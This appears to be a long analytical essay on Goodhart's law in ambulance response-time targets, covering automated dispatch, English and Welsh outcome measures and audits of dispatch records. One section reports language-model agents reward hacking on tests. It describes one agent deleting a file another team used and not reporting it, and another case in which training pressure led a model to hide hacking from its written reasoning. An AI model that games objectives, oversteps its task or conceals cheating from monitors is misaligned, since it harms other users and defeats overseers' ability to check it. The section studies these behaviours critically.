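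*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same simple model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error, and shows that the harm depends on how common extreme errors are. If the errors follow a normal distribution, pursuing the measure does little harm. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extremely good results, the options with the highest scores can be worse than those scoring slightly lower. For example, a tracking fault might make an ambulance across town appear to be in the next street. A program that searches the whole fleet for the shortest journey would pick that ambulance, while a dispatcher might remember where the crew had gone and notice the error.

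### What the software can change

Control-room staff in Wiltshire edited response times, but a service can use ordinary access controls to stop a program from doing the same. This is a good objection to the argument that automation amplifies the distortion, because it rules out the crudest kind of gaming. However, a program may still be able to improve the recorded times without editing them.

Under English rules, for example, the clock for a Category 2 call can start as late as four minutes after the call connects, but assigning a vehicle starts it at once. Suppose the call-taker is still asking questions after four minutes. One ambulance is free and seven minutes away, and another, five minutes away, will become free at the four-minute mark.

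| | Send the first ambulance at 1:00 | Wait and send the second at 4:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | 1:00 | 4:00 |
| Ambulance arrives | 8:00 | 9:00 |
| Recorded response time | 7:00 | 5:00 |
| Patient's wait since the call connected | 8:00 | 9:00 |

Waiting to assign an ambulance improves the recorded response time by two minutes but makes the patient wait a minute longer. A program that learned from recorded response times could learn to do this by trial and error, without anyone intending it to. It would need to be able to choose when to assign an ambulance, but Hua and Zaman's program, for example, assigns one to each call immediately. A designer could also remove the incentive by measuring every response from the moment the call connects.

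Letting a program set the categories would create a bigger gap. If the program were also rewarded for meeting the target, it could earn more reward by ranking remote callers as less urgent. Even without that reward, a model trained on past categories could learn the same habit from staff. Managers can also use simple software to change labels and clock starts, as South East Coast did in 2014. Whether the second premise holds therefore depends more on which decisions people give a program than on how advanced it is.

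### More thorough than staff

Gaming by people was patchy, and most English trusts showed no sign of altered times. Software would apply the same rule to every call.

Automation can either amplify the distortion or remove it, because a program applies the same objective to every call. In an extreme, invented example, meeting the target on any of 100 calls means sending an ambulance to the wrong patient. If dispatchers follow the target in 30 of them and use their judgement in the rest, 30 calls go wrong. A program that maximizes the share of calls reached in time gets all 100 wrong, while a program with a perfect measure of need gets none wrong.

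Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the problem grows with the power used to optimize the proxy, so they consider it especially important for AI. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the difficulties facing an AI system that is part of the world it acts on. It similarly argues that typical results are relatively safe, but that optimizing too hard leads to unusual situations in which the proxy no longer tracks the goal. A dispatch program that makes modest changes to current practice should therefore be less risky than one that searches for the highest possible score.

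The simulations support this part of the argument, since the coverage rule from Jagtenberg and colleagues reduced late arrivals but lengthened the average wait. A dispatcher could in principle follow the same rule, but would struggle to recalculate the coverage of every district before each decision.

A change in software can affect many more calls than staff change by hand. Staff in Wiltshire manually changed about ten response times a week, while South East Coast's software put more than 2,000 calls a week into its new categories. This is a rough comparison of scale, not of harm, because South East Coast was a much larger service and some of its patients benefited from the clinical review.

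Automation doesn't remove the incentive to distort records, because the people who choose a program's objective still have jobs to protect. A chief executive whose job depends on the target has a strong reason to buy the program that raises the measured result the most. That program could falsify records without having any personal reason to do so, because its objective already reflects the executive's incentive.

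Automation can also remove the discretion that staff use to soften a bad rule. A dispatcher can still send an ambulance to someone who has waited nine minutes, but a program that counts only calls reached within eight minutes gives that patient no priority. Nobody seems to have measured how often dispatchers made such exceptions, so the harm to patients from losing them is hard to estimate.

Discretion does not always help patients. Staff alleged that control rooms used it to put calls into whichever category suited the target. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers who saw the tool's recommendation would probably have made slightly better choices by always following it. Removing discretion is most dangerous when the objective is poor and staff can tell that it is.

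### Evidence from reward hacking

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its objective in ways its designers did not want. Most current evidence comes from agents built on language models, which can carry out long computer tasks by themselves. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its tests of these agents in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. On average across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

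The highest figure Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* is 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one failure Faisal describes, an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. It met its stated goal in a way that harmed the other team, much as a service can meet its target by making less urgent patients wait.

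These figures may understate the amount of cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the rates it found as lower bounds. Still, the large differences between models suggest that making systems more capable does not inevitably lead to reward hacking.

None of these percentages apply to ambulance dispatch. The dispatch programs tested in simulations choose from a fixed list of vehicles and waiting places. They cannot delete files, and their designers gave them no information about who might be checking. Language-model agents have far more options and can respond to the test itself. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability.

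Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the view that such behaviour is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That is a reasonable concern about the same agent in a more important job, but a weak basis for predicting how a different kind of program will behave. In both cases, though, a system searching hard for a high score will often find gaps its designers missed.

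The comparison would be much closer if a control room gave a language-model agent access to call notes, categories and time records, because the agent could then manipulate the measure itself. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) described the models in its experiments as too weak for such strategies, but warned that later ones might not be. Gray Swan's results make that warning relevant to any service planning to use agents this way.

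### Would anyone notice?

Gaming persisted in ambulance services even after the people running them had been warned about it. Bevan and Hamblin point out that problems with recording and with the definition of category A had come up in evidence in 2002. The government's 2005 review neither clarified which calls were life-threatening nor recommended checks for gaming, and staff in Wiltshire were still altering times in 2006.

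Software has an advantage here because its objective is written down. Inspectors in 2003 had to infer what staff had done from the pattern of recorded times, but anyone can read the cost formula that Guigues and colleagues published and question its penalty for sending an advanced crew when a basic one would do. A service could correct that penalty once and change every later decision.

However, people can't always predict an objective's effects by reading it. "Maximize the share of urgent calls reached within eight minutes" sounds sensible, and the longer average wait appears only when somebody runs the program and measures that wait. A model that assesses calls, such as the Swedish tool with its thousands of inputs, is even harder to check by reading. The public also cannot question an objective that a city or company has not disclosed.

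Monitoring can also fail if a system learns to avoid the signs that inspectors look for. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with it became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

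The pressure had reduced the evidence of cheating without reducing the cheating. Ambulance inspectors could make a similar mistake if they penalised services only for a suspicious drop in the number of responses recorded just after eight minutes. A service could avoid the penalty by starting the clock late on every call. A check is more reliable if nobody uses it as a target or trains the software to pass it.

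### When automation would correct the distortion

The claim that automation makes the distortion worse is a prediction supported by simulations and by analogies with human gaming and language-model agents, not by observations of a working AI dispatcher gaming a response-time target. The prediction is most convincing for a program that maximizes the share of calls reached within a time limit, can influence how calls are categorized or when the clock starts, and belongs to a service whose managers depend on the result.

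The same consistency could help patients if the objective better matched their needs. The program could maximize expected survival for cardiac arrest, but for other patients it would need to penalize pain and long waits, measured from the moment the call connects. It should also allow for uncertain journey times. Such a program would keep giving priority to a patient who had waited nine minutes, because the harm from waiting does not stop when the target is missed.

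A better objective would still be a proxy. Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some distortion is unavoidable, and Bevan and Hamblin cite theoretical work in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones prevented serious gaming. The program therefore needs limits on what it may do, even if more terms are added to the formula. It should not be able to change times or categories, or to leave anyone waiting indefinitely because someone else would benefit more.

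Somebody also has to compare the results with information the program does not optimize, and that person needs the authority to change the objective or switch the program off. Bevan and Hamblin argue that a measure that gave nobody a reason to game it would probably be too weak to improve anything, so checks against gaming should be part of the system from the start. For software, that means deciding before it goes live what evidence would show that patients were worse off.

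The hardest condition to meet may be that the government stops judging services by an eight-minute target. If it doesn't, a program that ignores the target can make a good service look bad. In the earlier example with two cardiac arrests, a service that followed the policy with the most survivors would fail a 75% target, and its managers would be under pressure to switch to the policy with a perfect score but about half as many survivors.

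## Measuring ambulance services by patient outcomes

England gave up the eight-minute target in 2017, and Wales followed in 2025. Both now publish outcomes for some patients, such as the share who survived a cardiac arrest, but they have kept response-time targets, which cover far more patients. Outcomes are hard to use because there are few survivors, services treat different mixes of patients, and a survival rate can rise even when no extra patient survives.

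### England's 2017 categories

Under the old rules, at least half of the people who rang 999 in England were supposed to get a response within eight minutes, a target that Turner and colleagues called simply not achievable. The reforms reserved the fastest response for a much smaller group. Three services began testing new categories in April 2016, but one category in the first version was too large to help dispatchers decide whom to reach first. In the second version, 6% to 11% of calls went into Category 1 and 42% to 56% into Category 2. The services also tried to separate patients who would need transport to hospital from those who would not, but crews transported a substantial share of both groups, so the evaluators doubted that the distinction was worth keeping.

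All three services reached 90% of Category 1 calls within 13 minutes and 95% within 16. Their performance held fairly steady during the trial while response times elsewhere got worse, and staff reported no safety problems linked to the new categories. Control-room staff broadly welcomed the change, though some crews thought certain calls were in the wrong category.

None of this shows that the new categories were better for patients. The longer-triage trial had control services, but for this second phase the evaluators could only describe trends in the three services that took part. They concluded that the new model was different from the old one, but that they could not call it "better" or "worse". After NHS England adopted new categories across the country in 2017, no English services remained on the old rules for a later comparison. The decision was still defensible on grounds of efficiency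 rather than survival, because the old target was unachievable and wasted ambulances.

### The Category 2 standard

Shrinking the top category left most of the serious calls in Category 2. In January 2026, 429,214 of the 837,464 incidents NHS Providers counted in England, or 51%, were Category 2. This category has much the same problem as the old eight-minute group, because one standard covers strokes, heart attacks and many patients who turn out to be much less ill.

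That standard is an average of 18 minutes. NHS England temporarily relaxed it to 30 as part of a plan to recover urgent and emergency care, and average response times have since fluctuated around 30 minutes.

| Month | Average Category 2 response time |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 32:42 |
| January 2026 | 35:04 |
| April 2026 | 24:27 |
| July 2026 | 29:49 |

April's average was the quickest since April 2021, according to NHS England. July's average was 11 seconds within the relaxed 30-minute standard for Category 2 calls, but almost 12 minutes over the original one. England therefore met the relaxed target that month, but relaxing it did not make a 30-minute wait safer for someone having a stroke. About one patient in ten also waited more than an hour, against a standard of 40 minutes.

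England has six response-time standards across four categories, counting the original 18-minute standard. Ambulance services met only one of them in July, according to NHS England, by reaching 90% of Category 1 calls within 15 minutes. The average Category 1 response time was 8 minutes, compared with a standard of 7. The 90th percentile was 4 hours 20 minutes in Category 3, more than twice the two-hour standard, and 5 hours 37 minutes in Category 4, where the standard is three hours.

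An average response time gives dispatchers a reason not to neglect calls that are already late, but it still measures speed. In *Written evidence (AES0028)*, Wankhade, Murphy and Heath told a House of Lords inquiry that the 2017 reforms had improved how England assesses ambulance services, but that response targets still dominated.

### What England measures besides speed

England's clinical indicators cover four conditions. For cardiac arrest, NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators Clinical Outcomes for January 2026* lists the share of patients whose heartbeat was restored (ROSC), the share alive after 30 days, and the share who received a "care bundle", a set of checks and treatments that every suitable patient should get. The heart-attack measures are a care bundle and the time to treatment in hospital. The stroke measures are how long patients take to reach hospital, have a brain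 scan and receive clot-dissolving drugs. The only measure for falls is a care bundle.

Only the two cardiac-arrest rates measure how patients fared. The others measure what staff did or how long it took. Turner and colleagues said much the same of the indicators they helped revise in 2017, and called for a properly funded national programme to develop measures of patient outcomes.

Even so, the stroke indicators are a real improvement on a single response time. In March 2026, patients took an average of 1 hour 28 minutes to get from the 999 call to hospital. Sending a lone paramedic in a car to meet a response-time target would not shorten that journey. The average time from arrival at hospital to a scan was 1 hour 10 minutes, but the average time from arrival to clot-dissolving drugs was 60 minutes, even though patients need the scan first. This is probably because the second average covers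 only patients who got the drugs, and hospitals rush those patients to the scanner. A patient who arrived too late for the drugs would not be counted in it.

The falls measure has a bigger gap because it ignores how long patients wait. It covers people aged 65 and over whom a crew examines after a low fall and leaves at home. An older woman who spent the night on the floor would count as a success if the crew examined her thoroughly in the morning. In March 2026, 1,682 of 2,904 eligible patients (57.9%) received the full care bundle, up from 56.3% in December, a difference that could be chance. Services with more than 300 eligible patients in a month choose 300 at random, which prevents them from submitting only their best records.

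### What Wales changed

Wales kept the eight-minute target longer than any other part of the United Kingdom. By 2025, it required the ambulance service to reach 65% of Red calls, the immediately life-threatening ones, within eight minutes. The Welsh Ambulance Service's *Ambulance Performance Framework Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a task group of clinicians and NHS leaders found no evidence that the target improved outcomes. The group also found that the Red category had grown too broad, so ambulances were rushing to people who turned out to be well enough to stay at home.

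The finding about evidence is fair for an eight-minute limit, although faster responses do help people in cardiac arrest. But the timing of the change was awkward, because the service was probably reaching no more than half of Red patients within eight minutes when ministers replaced the target. Bro Radio's *Ambulance response target to be scrapped* reports that the typical Red response had slowed from 4 minutes 30 seconds before the pandemic to 8 minutes 17 seconds in early 2025. In its own guide, the ambulance service answers the question of whether this was just moving the goalposts by saying that the old rule judged a response by the threshold, whether or not the patient survived. That is a good argument against the threshold, but critics can accept it and still suspect that missing the target made ministers keener to drop it.

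The new framework began as a pilot on 1 July 2025, with two categories for the most serious calls. Three more categories followed in December. The measures below come from the Welsh Ambulance Service's *Shifting the Response Paradigm* (2026).

| Category | Patients | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Purple | Cardiac or respiratory arrest | ROSC; times to identify the arrest, start resuscitation instructions and get a defibrillator there; response time |
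| Red | High risk of arrest, such as choking or a severe allergic reaction | Response time; pain, vital signs and blood oxygen |
| Orange | Likely to need prompt tests, treatment or transport, such as heart attack or stroke | Response time of the most appropriate vehicle; stroke and heart-attack care, including time to reach hospital |
| Yellow | Need further assessment | Response time of the most appropriate vehicle; where patients ended up |
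| Green | Ambulance or community staff may be able to provide all the care | Same as Yellow |

Calls outside the Purple and Red categories go first to a paramedic or nurse for rapid screening. A clinician decides whether the patient needs a face-to-face response and, if so, in which category.

For Purple calls, the main measure is the percentage of patients whose heartbeat returns and lasts until they reach hospital. But Miles (2025), the Welsh health secretary at the time, also expected crews to respond to both Purple and Red calls in an average of six to eight minutes. In the official targets, that average is a median, and 90% of responses should also take less than 20 minutes.

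Wales still uses response-time targets. Its new standard is a median response time of eight minutes, which means that crews reach half of the patients within eight minutes. In this respect it is looser than the old 65% target and similar to the rule from the mid-1990s. Unlike that rule, the Welsh standard covers only the most urgent calls and is used alongside a measure of what happened to the patient.

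Measuring response times in the lower categories by when the "most appropriate" vehicle arrives should discourage managers from sending a car just to stop the clock. But somebody has to decide which vehicle was appropriate, and if staff could decide after the first vehicle arrived, they could choose whichever one made the response look fastest.

### The first year in Wales

In June 2026, crews met both time standards for Purple calls, with a median of 7 minutes 42 seconds and a 90th percentile of 18 minutes 20 seconds, according to the Welsh Government. They missed both standards for Red calls, with a median of 9 minutes 32 seconds and a 90th percentile of 23 minutes 15 seconds. Red calls were about five times as common as Purple calls, at 5,013 compared with 990.

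Waits were much longer for the 12,448 Orange calls. The median was 1 hour 53 minutes in January 2026 and has been below an hour and a half since. NHS Wales Joint Commissioning Committee's *Emergency Ambulance Performance* (2026) reports that the service aims to get patients to the hospital door within 90 minutes of the call. In January, the median Orange wait for help to arrive was already longer than that. These times are not comparable with England's Category 2 average, because the categories differ and a median is less affected than a mean by very long waits.

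The headline outcome measure has shown no clear improvement. The figures below come from the Welsh Government, except February's, which Caerphilly Observer reported.

| Month | Patients with a heartbeat on arrival at hospital |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 21.4% |
| August 2025 | 27.4% |
| September 2025 | 23.7% |
| December 2025 | 21.9% |
| February 2026 | 21.4% |
| June 2026 | 20.3% |

These percentages cover only the patients whom crews tried to resuscitate, a smaller group than the 800 to 1,000 Purple calls a month. If there were 250 attempts a month, for example, two months could easily differ by 7 percentage points through chance alone, so the jump in August and the low figure in June may be due to chance. With 3,000 attempts over a year, the margin of error would be about 1.5 points either way, so an annual figure for the whole of Wales would be far more useful.

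Local monthly figures are even less useful. In February, 23.3% of patients in Gwent, in south-east Wales, arrived at hospital with a heartbeat, compared with 21.4% across Wales. If crews there had attempted 50 resuscitations, one patient would have accounted for the gap.

In support of the framework, the Welsh Ambulance Service says that Ireland, Scotland and Australia already focus on outcomes and that survival there has improved. This does not show that focusing on outcomes caused the improvement. In Sweden, survival rose even as ambulances got slower. Wales also paid for 500 more public defibrillators when it launched the framework, so a rise in survival there could have more than one cause.

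### No verdict on the pilot

The BBC's *Ambulance targets overhaul to 'save more lives'* reported that the framework would become permanent from August 2026 if the one-year pilot succeeded. The commissioners did not expect the evaluators' first report until November. As of early December, neither the evaluators nor the Welsh Government seems to have published an assessment of the pilot year or a decision to make the framework permanent. The framework is still in use, and statisticians under the new government that took office in 2026 continue to report against its targets.

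Edge Hill University won the evaluation contract and is working with Swansea University. The Welsh Ambulance Service's *Clinical Model Transformation Evaluation* (2025) lists the contract at £457,898 before tax, running from September 2025 to September 2028. The evaluators must review earlier research, establish how safe and effective the service was before the changes, and report after each phase and at the end.

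The evaluators' contract started two months after the new categories did, so they have to reconstruct the starting point from old records, and the old Red figures are not comparable with the new ones. All of Wales switched at once, so there is no Welsh control group. Hospital handovers have also been changing. Healthcare Today's *Delayed ambulance handovers remain a major challenge in Wales* (2026) reports that inspectors found improvements at the ambulance service but wanted further progress on handover delays. If waits shorten because hospitals release ambulances sooner, the evaluators should not credit the new categories. The ambulance service is also the client for its own evaluation, which is common but is a good reason to publish the reports in full.

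### Seventeen hours on the floor

In November 2026, a coroner raised concerns about ambulance delays after the deaths of two women in north Wales who had fallen at home. Newton (2026) reports in *Call for ambulance delay action after deaths of women who waited* that emergency services took between 17 and 24 hours to arrive after the first 999 calls.

Someone who has fallen but is awake and breathing would not normally be a Purple or Red patient, so a wait like these women's would not affect the ROSC rate or the six-to-eight-minute median. It might not affect the published figures for the lower categories either, because the few longest waits can grow without changing a median or a 90th percentile.

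The two women's deaths show how much can go wrong outside the categories that get the most attention. Falls and breathlessness are the two most common reasons for 999 calls in Wales. However, two deaths are not enough to establish whether the new framework made such waits more or less common, and the delays alone do not prove that either woman would have survived with faster help.

In 2025 the Welsh government set a target for falls based on hospital admissions rather than waits. It wanted 25% fewer people to go to an emergency department and be admitted after a fall that caused little or no injury by March 2026. Avoiding an unnecessary hospital stay is good for older patients, but crews could also reduce admissions by leaving people at home who should have gone to hospital. The target should therefore be paired with a measure of how many patients left at home call again or die soon afterwards.

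### American quality measures

The United States has no national response-time rule. Its best-known national measures come from the National EMS Quality Alliance, which ambulance and emergency-care organizations set up. Services use them voluntarily. The measures include the share of patients with low blood sugar who received treatment for it, the share of suspected stroke patients for whom the crew recorded a stroke assessment, and the share of emergency responses made without lights and sirens.

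Like most of the English indicators, these mainly describe what crews did. That makes them easier to act on than survival rates, because a manager can see which patients missed a treatment and find out why. It also means better paperwork can raise a score. A crew that ticks "stroke assessment done" after a hurried glance gets the same credit as one that examined the patient properly.

The siren measure discourages the fast driving that a response-time target encourages, so it is useful alongside one. If it were the only measure, a service could get a perfect score by driving slowly even to patients in cardiac arrest.

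Industry bodies and people who work with them have written much of the American case for change. In *Measuring what matters*, a column on the trade site EMS1, Zavadsky and Lawrence (2026) call for ambulance services to measure outcomes instead of activity. The research on response times supports them well. But companies that pay penalties for late ambulances would also benefit from looser time limits, so a city that gives up a limit should ask for evidence on outcomes in return, not just a promise to collect it.

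### Too few survivors to rank

Suppose an ambulance service attempts 400 resuscitations in a year and 32 patients (8%) survive. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 11%. A neighbouring service with a rate of 10% might be better, equally good or slightly worse. The interval narrows slowly as the number of resuscitations grows.

| Resuscitation attempts | Survivors at 8% | Approximate 95% interval |
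|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 3% to 13% |
| 400 | 32 | 5% to 11% |
| 1,200 | 96 | 6.5% to 9.5% |
| 3,600 | 288 | 7.1% to 8.9% |

If ten services gave equally good care to identical patients, and each made 400 resuscitation attempts a year with a true survival rate of 8%, the highest reported rate in a year would typically be about 10% and the lowest about 6%. In a league table, one service would look good and another bad purely by chance. Each service would need about 3,200 attempts, or eight years of data, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between 8% and 10%. By then, many of the managers and crews would have changed.

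Penalties like those attached to England's star ratings would fall partly at random if they depended on a yearly survival rate. Managers who cannot control a figure by improving care also have more reason to manipulate it. Survival rates are better suited to tracking a whole country, or to identifying a service whose results stay far below the rest for several years.

This problem affects ROSC less because ROSC is more common. With 400 attempts and a rate of 25%, the interval is about 21% to 29%, which is much narrower relative to the rate. That is a sensible reason for Wales to prefer ROSC as a monthly measure. But a restored heartbeat is further from what patients want, which is to survive with their minds intact.

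A treatment can greatly increase the share of cardiac-arrest patients whose heartbeat returns, known as return of spontaneous circulation (ROSC), while saving few additional lives. In PARAMEDIC2, a British trial published by Gavin Perkins and colleagues in 2018, ambulance crews gave about 8,000 cardiac-arrest patients either adrenaline or a placebo. The heartbeat returned in 36% of the adrenaline group and 12% of the placebo group. After 30 days, 3.2% and 2.4% were alive, a difference of less than one life per 100 patients, and severe brain damage was more common among the survivors who had received adrenaline. ROSC is therefore also a proxy, although it is much closer to survival than a response vehicle's arrival time is.

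### Changing who counts

A survival rate also depends on which patients are counted. Suppose that crews attempt 60 resuscitations and restore 15 heartbeats, a rate of 25%. The next year they face the same patients but do not attempt resuscitation in the ten most hopeless cases. They still restore 15 heartbeats, but out of 50 attempts, so the rate rises to 30%. The change has helped no patients, and it has done harm if any of those ten had a small chance of survival.

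If crews withheld resuscitation to protect the published rate, it would be harder to detect than changing a response time from 8:20 to 7:55. Crews have good reasons not to start resuscitation when a patient has clearly been dead for hours or had refused it in advance, but some cases are doubtful. The figures would be the same whether crews had become more realistic about those cases or were protecting the rate. There is no evidence that Welsh crews are protecting the rate, but nobody could tell from the published percentage if they were.

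The obvious safeguard is to publish the number of arrests and the number of resuscitation attempts alongside the rate. If there were 100 arrests each year in the example, crews restored a heartbeat in 15% of them in both years, but the share of patients they tried to resuscitate fell from 60% to 50%. An auditor could start by investigating that fall. However, using all arrests as the denominator penalizes a service that attends many people who died long before anyone found them.

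Staff could also change how they describe patients. England's separate survival rate for the Utstein group, the patients with the best prospects, includes only people whose collapse was seen by someone. If crews were unsure whether anyone saw a collapse, and recorded it as unseen whenever the patient died, the survival rate would rise.

### Adjusting for how ill patients were

Fair comparisons between services need risk adjustment, a correction for differences in how ill patients were to begin with. The usual method uses records from many services to estimate each patient's chance of survival from facts such as age and the type of cardiac arrest. The sum of these chances is the number of survivors an average service would be expected to have with the same patients. In the invented example below, the chance is 30% for patients with the best prospects and 5% for everyone else.

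| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best prospects | 120 | 60 |
| Other patients | 280 | 340 |
| Expected survivors | 36 + 14 = 50 | 18 + 17 = 35 |
| Actual survivors | 46 | 40 |
| Survival rate | 11.5% | 10.0% |
| Actual divided by expected | 0.92 | 1.14 |

Service A has the higher survival rate, but that rate is lower than expected for its patients. Service B's patients were less likely to survive, but more of them did than expected. Adjusting for these differences reverses the ranking but doesn't rule out chance. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.2 for A and from about 0.8 to 1.5 for B, so either service could be average.

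For patients who are not in cardiac arrest, the estimates need much more information, but ambulance records often end when the patient reaches hospital. In a programme called PhOEBE (Prehospital Outcomes for Evidence Based Evaluation), researchers at the University of Sheffield linked ambulance records from Yorkshire and the East Midlands with hospital records and death registrations. They used the combined data to build measures that adjusted for differences between patients.

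One of these was the share of patients with serious emergency conditions who survived to hospital admission and for seven days afterwards. Others covered whether call-takers recognised serious conditions, whether crews left people at home who should probably have gone to hospital, and whether they took people to hospital who needed no treatment there. Together they would detect many failures that response times miss. If crews met a falls target by leaving too many people at home, for example, the linked records could show how many of those people went to hospital or died soon afterwards.

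Getting and linking the data for PhOEBE took so long that the researchers could not test the measures in everyday use. They also found that other services affected the results. Whether a patient survives seven days depends on the hospital as well as the ambulance crew, so a service that delivers patients to a struggling hospital may look worse than it is. Adding hospital quality to the model might help, but not if the crew chose the wrong hospital.

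As in studies of response times, adjustment can hide the harm that delay causes. A rhythm that a shock can correct usually fades to a flat line within minutes. If Service A's ambulances became slower and this moved 40 of its patients with the best prospects into the other group, its expected number of survivors would fall from 50 to 40. The actual number would fall too, so the ratio of the two could stay much the same while about ten more people died. Analysts should therefore adjust for factors settled before the call, such as age and existing illness, and be cautious about adjusting for anything that could have changed during the wait.

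### Why some time standards should stay

Response times are more practical to use than outcomes because they are recorded for nearly every patient crews visit and are available almost immediately. English ambulance crews visited 665,355 patients in July 2026. If waits had doubled in one city that month, managers could have known within days. A rise in deaths among that city's patients would have taken months to measure and might never have stood out from ordinary variation.

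For cardiac arrest, a service can time the steps that lead to survival as well as the ambulance's arrival. Wales does this, and its call-takers took a median of 2 minutes 9 seconds to identify an arrest in September 2025 but 2 minutes 57 seconds in June 2026. The rate of return of spontaneous circulation (ROSC) could not have revealed this delay. The lower ROSC rate in June may be chance, but the extra 48 seconds is worth investigating whether or not deaths have risen, because chest compressions often cannot start until someone recognises the arrest.

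For stroke and heart attack, ambulance services and hospitals would have to share a standard for the total time to treatment. In other emergencies, pain is reason enough to limit waiting times, even if the delay does not affect survival. The limit could be generous, perhaps a few hours, provided that the service times each wait from when the caller first connects and publishes every wait over the limit.

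A standard of this kind could again lead control rooms to neglect patients who have already waited beyond the limit. Publishing how long the longest waits were, as well as how many exceeded the limit, would give managers a reason to keep trying to reach these patients. A clinician should also call patients back while they wait, since someone who was comfortable after a fall at noon may be seriously ill by evening.

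## Auditing a dispatch system

A control room's own figures are poor evidence of whether a response-time target has distorted them. An auditor needs to compare them with a separate source, such as another organisation's records or a second opinion on the same calls. City auditors have checked recorded times against benchmarks, and researchers have linked ambulance calls to hospital and death records. Most other checks have only been proposed or used in research projects.

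### Checking the clock

For most emergency calls, the telephone network logs when the call connected, and the ambulance's tracker logs where the vehicle was at each moment. An auditor can use these logs to recalculate the response time and compare it with the dispatch record. Small differences are normal, but they should be no larger for responses close to the limit than for others. If staff have been changing 8:20 to 7:55, the recorded arrivals just under eight minutes will conflict with the tracker data unusually often. The comparison would also show if a service starts every clock 30 seconds late, which the search for a gap just after eight minutes cannot detect.

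The online *Fire & EMS CAD Calls* (2026) from the City of Eugene, Oregon, lists the stages of each response and appears to give two arrival times, one that the crew reported and one that the system recorded automatically. For a medical call received at 2:27:15 a.m. on 3 September, the crew's time is 2:35:14 and the system's is 2:35:22, so the response took 7 minutes 59 seconds by the first record and 8 minutes 7 seconds by the second. A crew might press the button just before it stops, so this gap alone isn't a sign of tampering. But with a year of such pairs, an auditor could see whether crews reported arrival before they had stopped mainly when they were about to be late.

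The check does not show whether the call was in the right category, or how long the crew took to get from the kerb to the patient. Trackers can also lose their signal. A service that holds all the records could alter all of them, so the auditor should get the telephone log from the telephone company. No ambulance service is known to publish a full comparison of this kind, and in England whistle-blowers helped to expose the problems of 2006 and 2015.

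Published audits are usually simpler and compare recorded times with a benchmark. The New Orleans Office of Inspector General's *New Orleans EMS Response Time Audit* (2026) covers 33,001 dispatches to patients who needed advanced care and transport in the year to September 2024. The auditors used a national fire-protection standard that gives crews one minute to set off and eight to travel, and expects 90% of responses to meet those limits. In New Orleans, 71% of responses took longer than the combined nine minutes. The ambulance service had no written objective for its overall response time and told the auditors it was concentrating more on patient outcomes.

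The auditors left out the time before the control room notified the ambulance service, because a different agency handles the calls. They therefore also left out any time a call had to wait for a free ambulance before it could be passed on. The excluded time mattered in Toronto, where ambulances met their response-time targets about 80% of the time in 2023 but the overall response time, including dispatch, had gone up, according to the Toronto Auditor General's *Toronto Paramedic Services*.

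### The firefighters' logs in Denver

In Denver, fire crews and ambulances from Denver Health, the public hospital system, go to many of the same patients. Fire crews often arrive first and wait, so they can time the ambulance's arrival themselves. Carey (2026), in *Denver ambulance response times exceed 9 minutes on nearly 8,000 calls*, reports that firefighters had been keeping their own logs of ambulance delays, and that over seven months 7,865 of Denver Health's responses to Priority 1 calls took more than nine minutes, or about 37 a day. Calculating a failure rate would also require the total number of Priority 1 calls.

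The fire department had collected such figures before. Denver7's *Denver Fire data shows how long firefighters waited for Denver Health paramedics* reports 22,628 calls in 2021 on which a fire crew waited more than five minutes for an ambulance. The wait exceeded ten minutes on 7,816 of those calls and forty minutes on 141. Denver Health called the database misleading, partly because some calls do not need an ambulance at first, but declined to release its own. The fire department stood by its method. The 7,816 figure counts fire crews' waits over a whole year, while the 7,865 figure counts ambulance response times over seven months, so their similarity is not evidence that nothing changed in five years.

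People who disagree about how long an ambulance took can both have accurate records. Suppose a call connects at noon, a fire crew arrives at 12:05, a dispatcher assigns an ambulance at 12:10, and the ambulance arrives at 12:17. The firefighters would log a 12-minute wait for the ambulance, but the patient would have waited 17 minutes. A clock started when the dispatcher assigned the ambulance would show 7 minutes.

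Denver Health's contract required it to reach 85% of calls in under 8 minutes 59 seconds, counting from when the call was received. Westword's *Whoops!* reports that for 45 months Denver Health instead counted from when an ambulance was assigned. Administrators had assured everyone who asked that the calculation was correct. They noticed the discrepancy in about 2008, while gathering information for a city audit, and blamed contract wording that nobody had updated. The auditor had not yet found anything, so in this case having to produce the data was enough to reveal the discrepancy.

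A later audit, in 2024, examined 64,868 Denver Health incidents. Denver Gazette's *Denver fails to meet emergency response time goals, audit says* (2024) reports that the 90th percentile response time was 14 minutes 6 seconds, against a goal of 10 minutes 30 seconds. The auditors also worried that one analyst maintained the response-time data and had written the procedures with little oversight, even though the city's agreement with Denver Health required certain calls to be identified and excluded. The head of the city's safety department disputed this finding. According to Westword, the department also rejected the auditors' advice to track the total time from when a 911 operator answers to when help arrives.

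The firefighters' logs can show that the response clock started late, or that an ambulance was recorded as arriving before it did, because the firefighters were with the patient and work for a different organisation. The logs don't cover calls that no fire crew attended or the time before the crew arrived. If firefighters record only the waits that anger them, the logs can show that long delays happened but can't be used to calculate an average. Firefighters who have complained about the ambulances for years also aren't neutral witnesses. Matching their logs to the ambulance trackers, call by call, would resolve much of this uncertainty, but nobody is reported to have done it.

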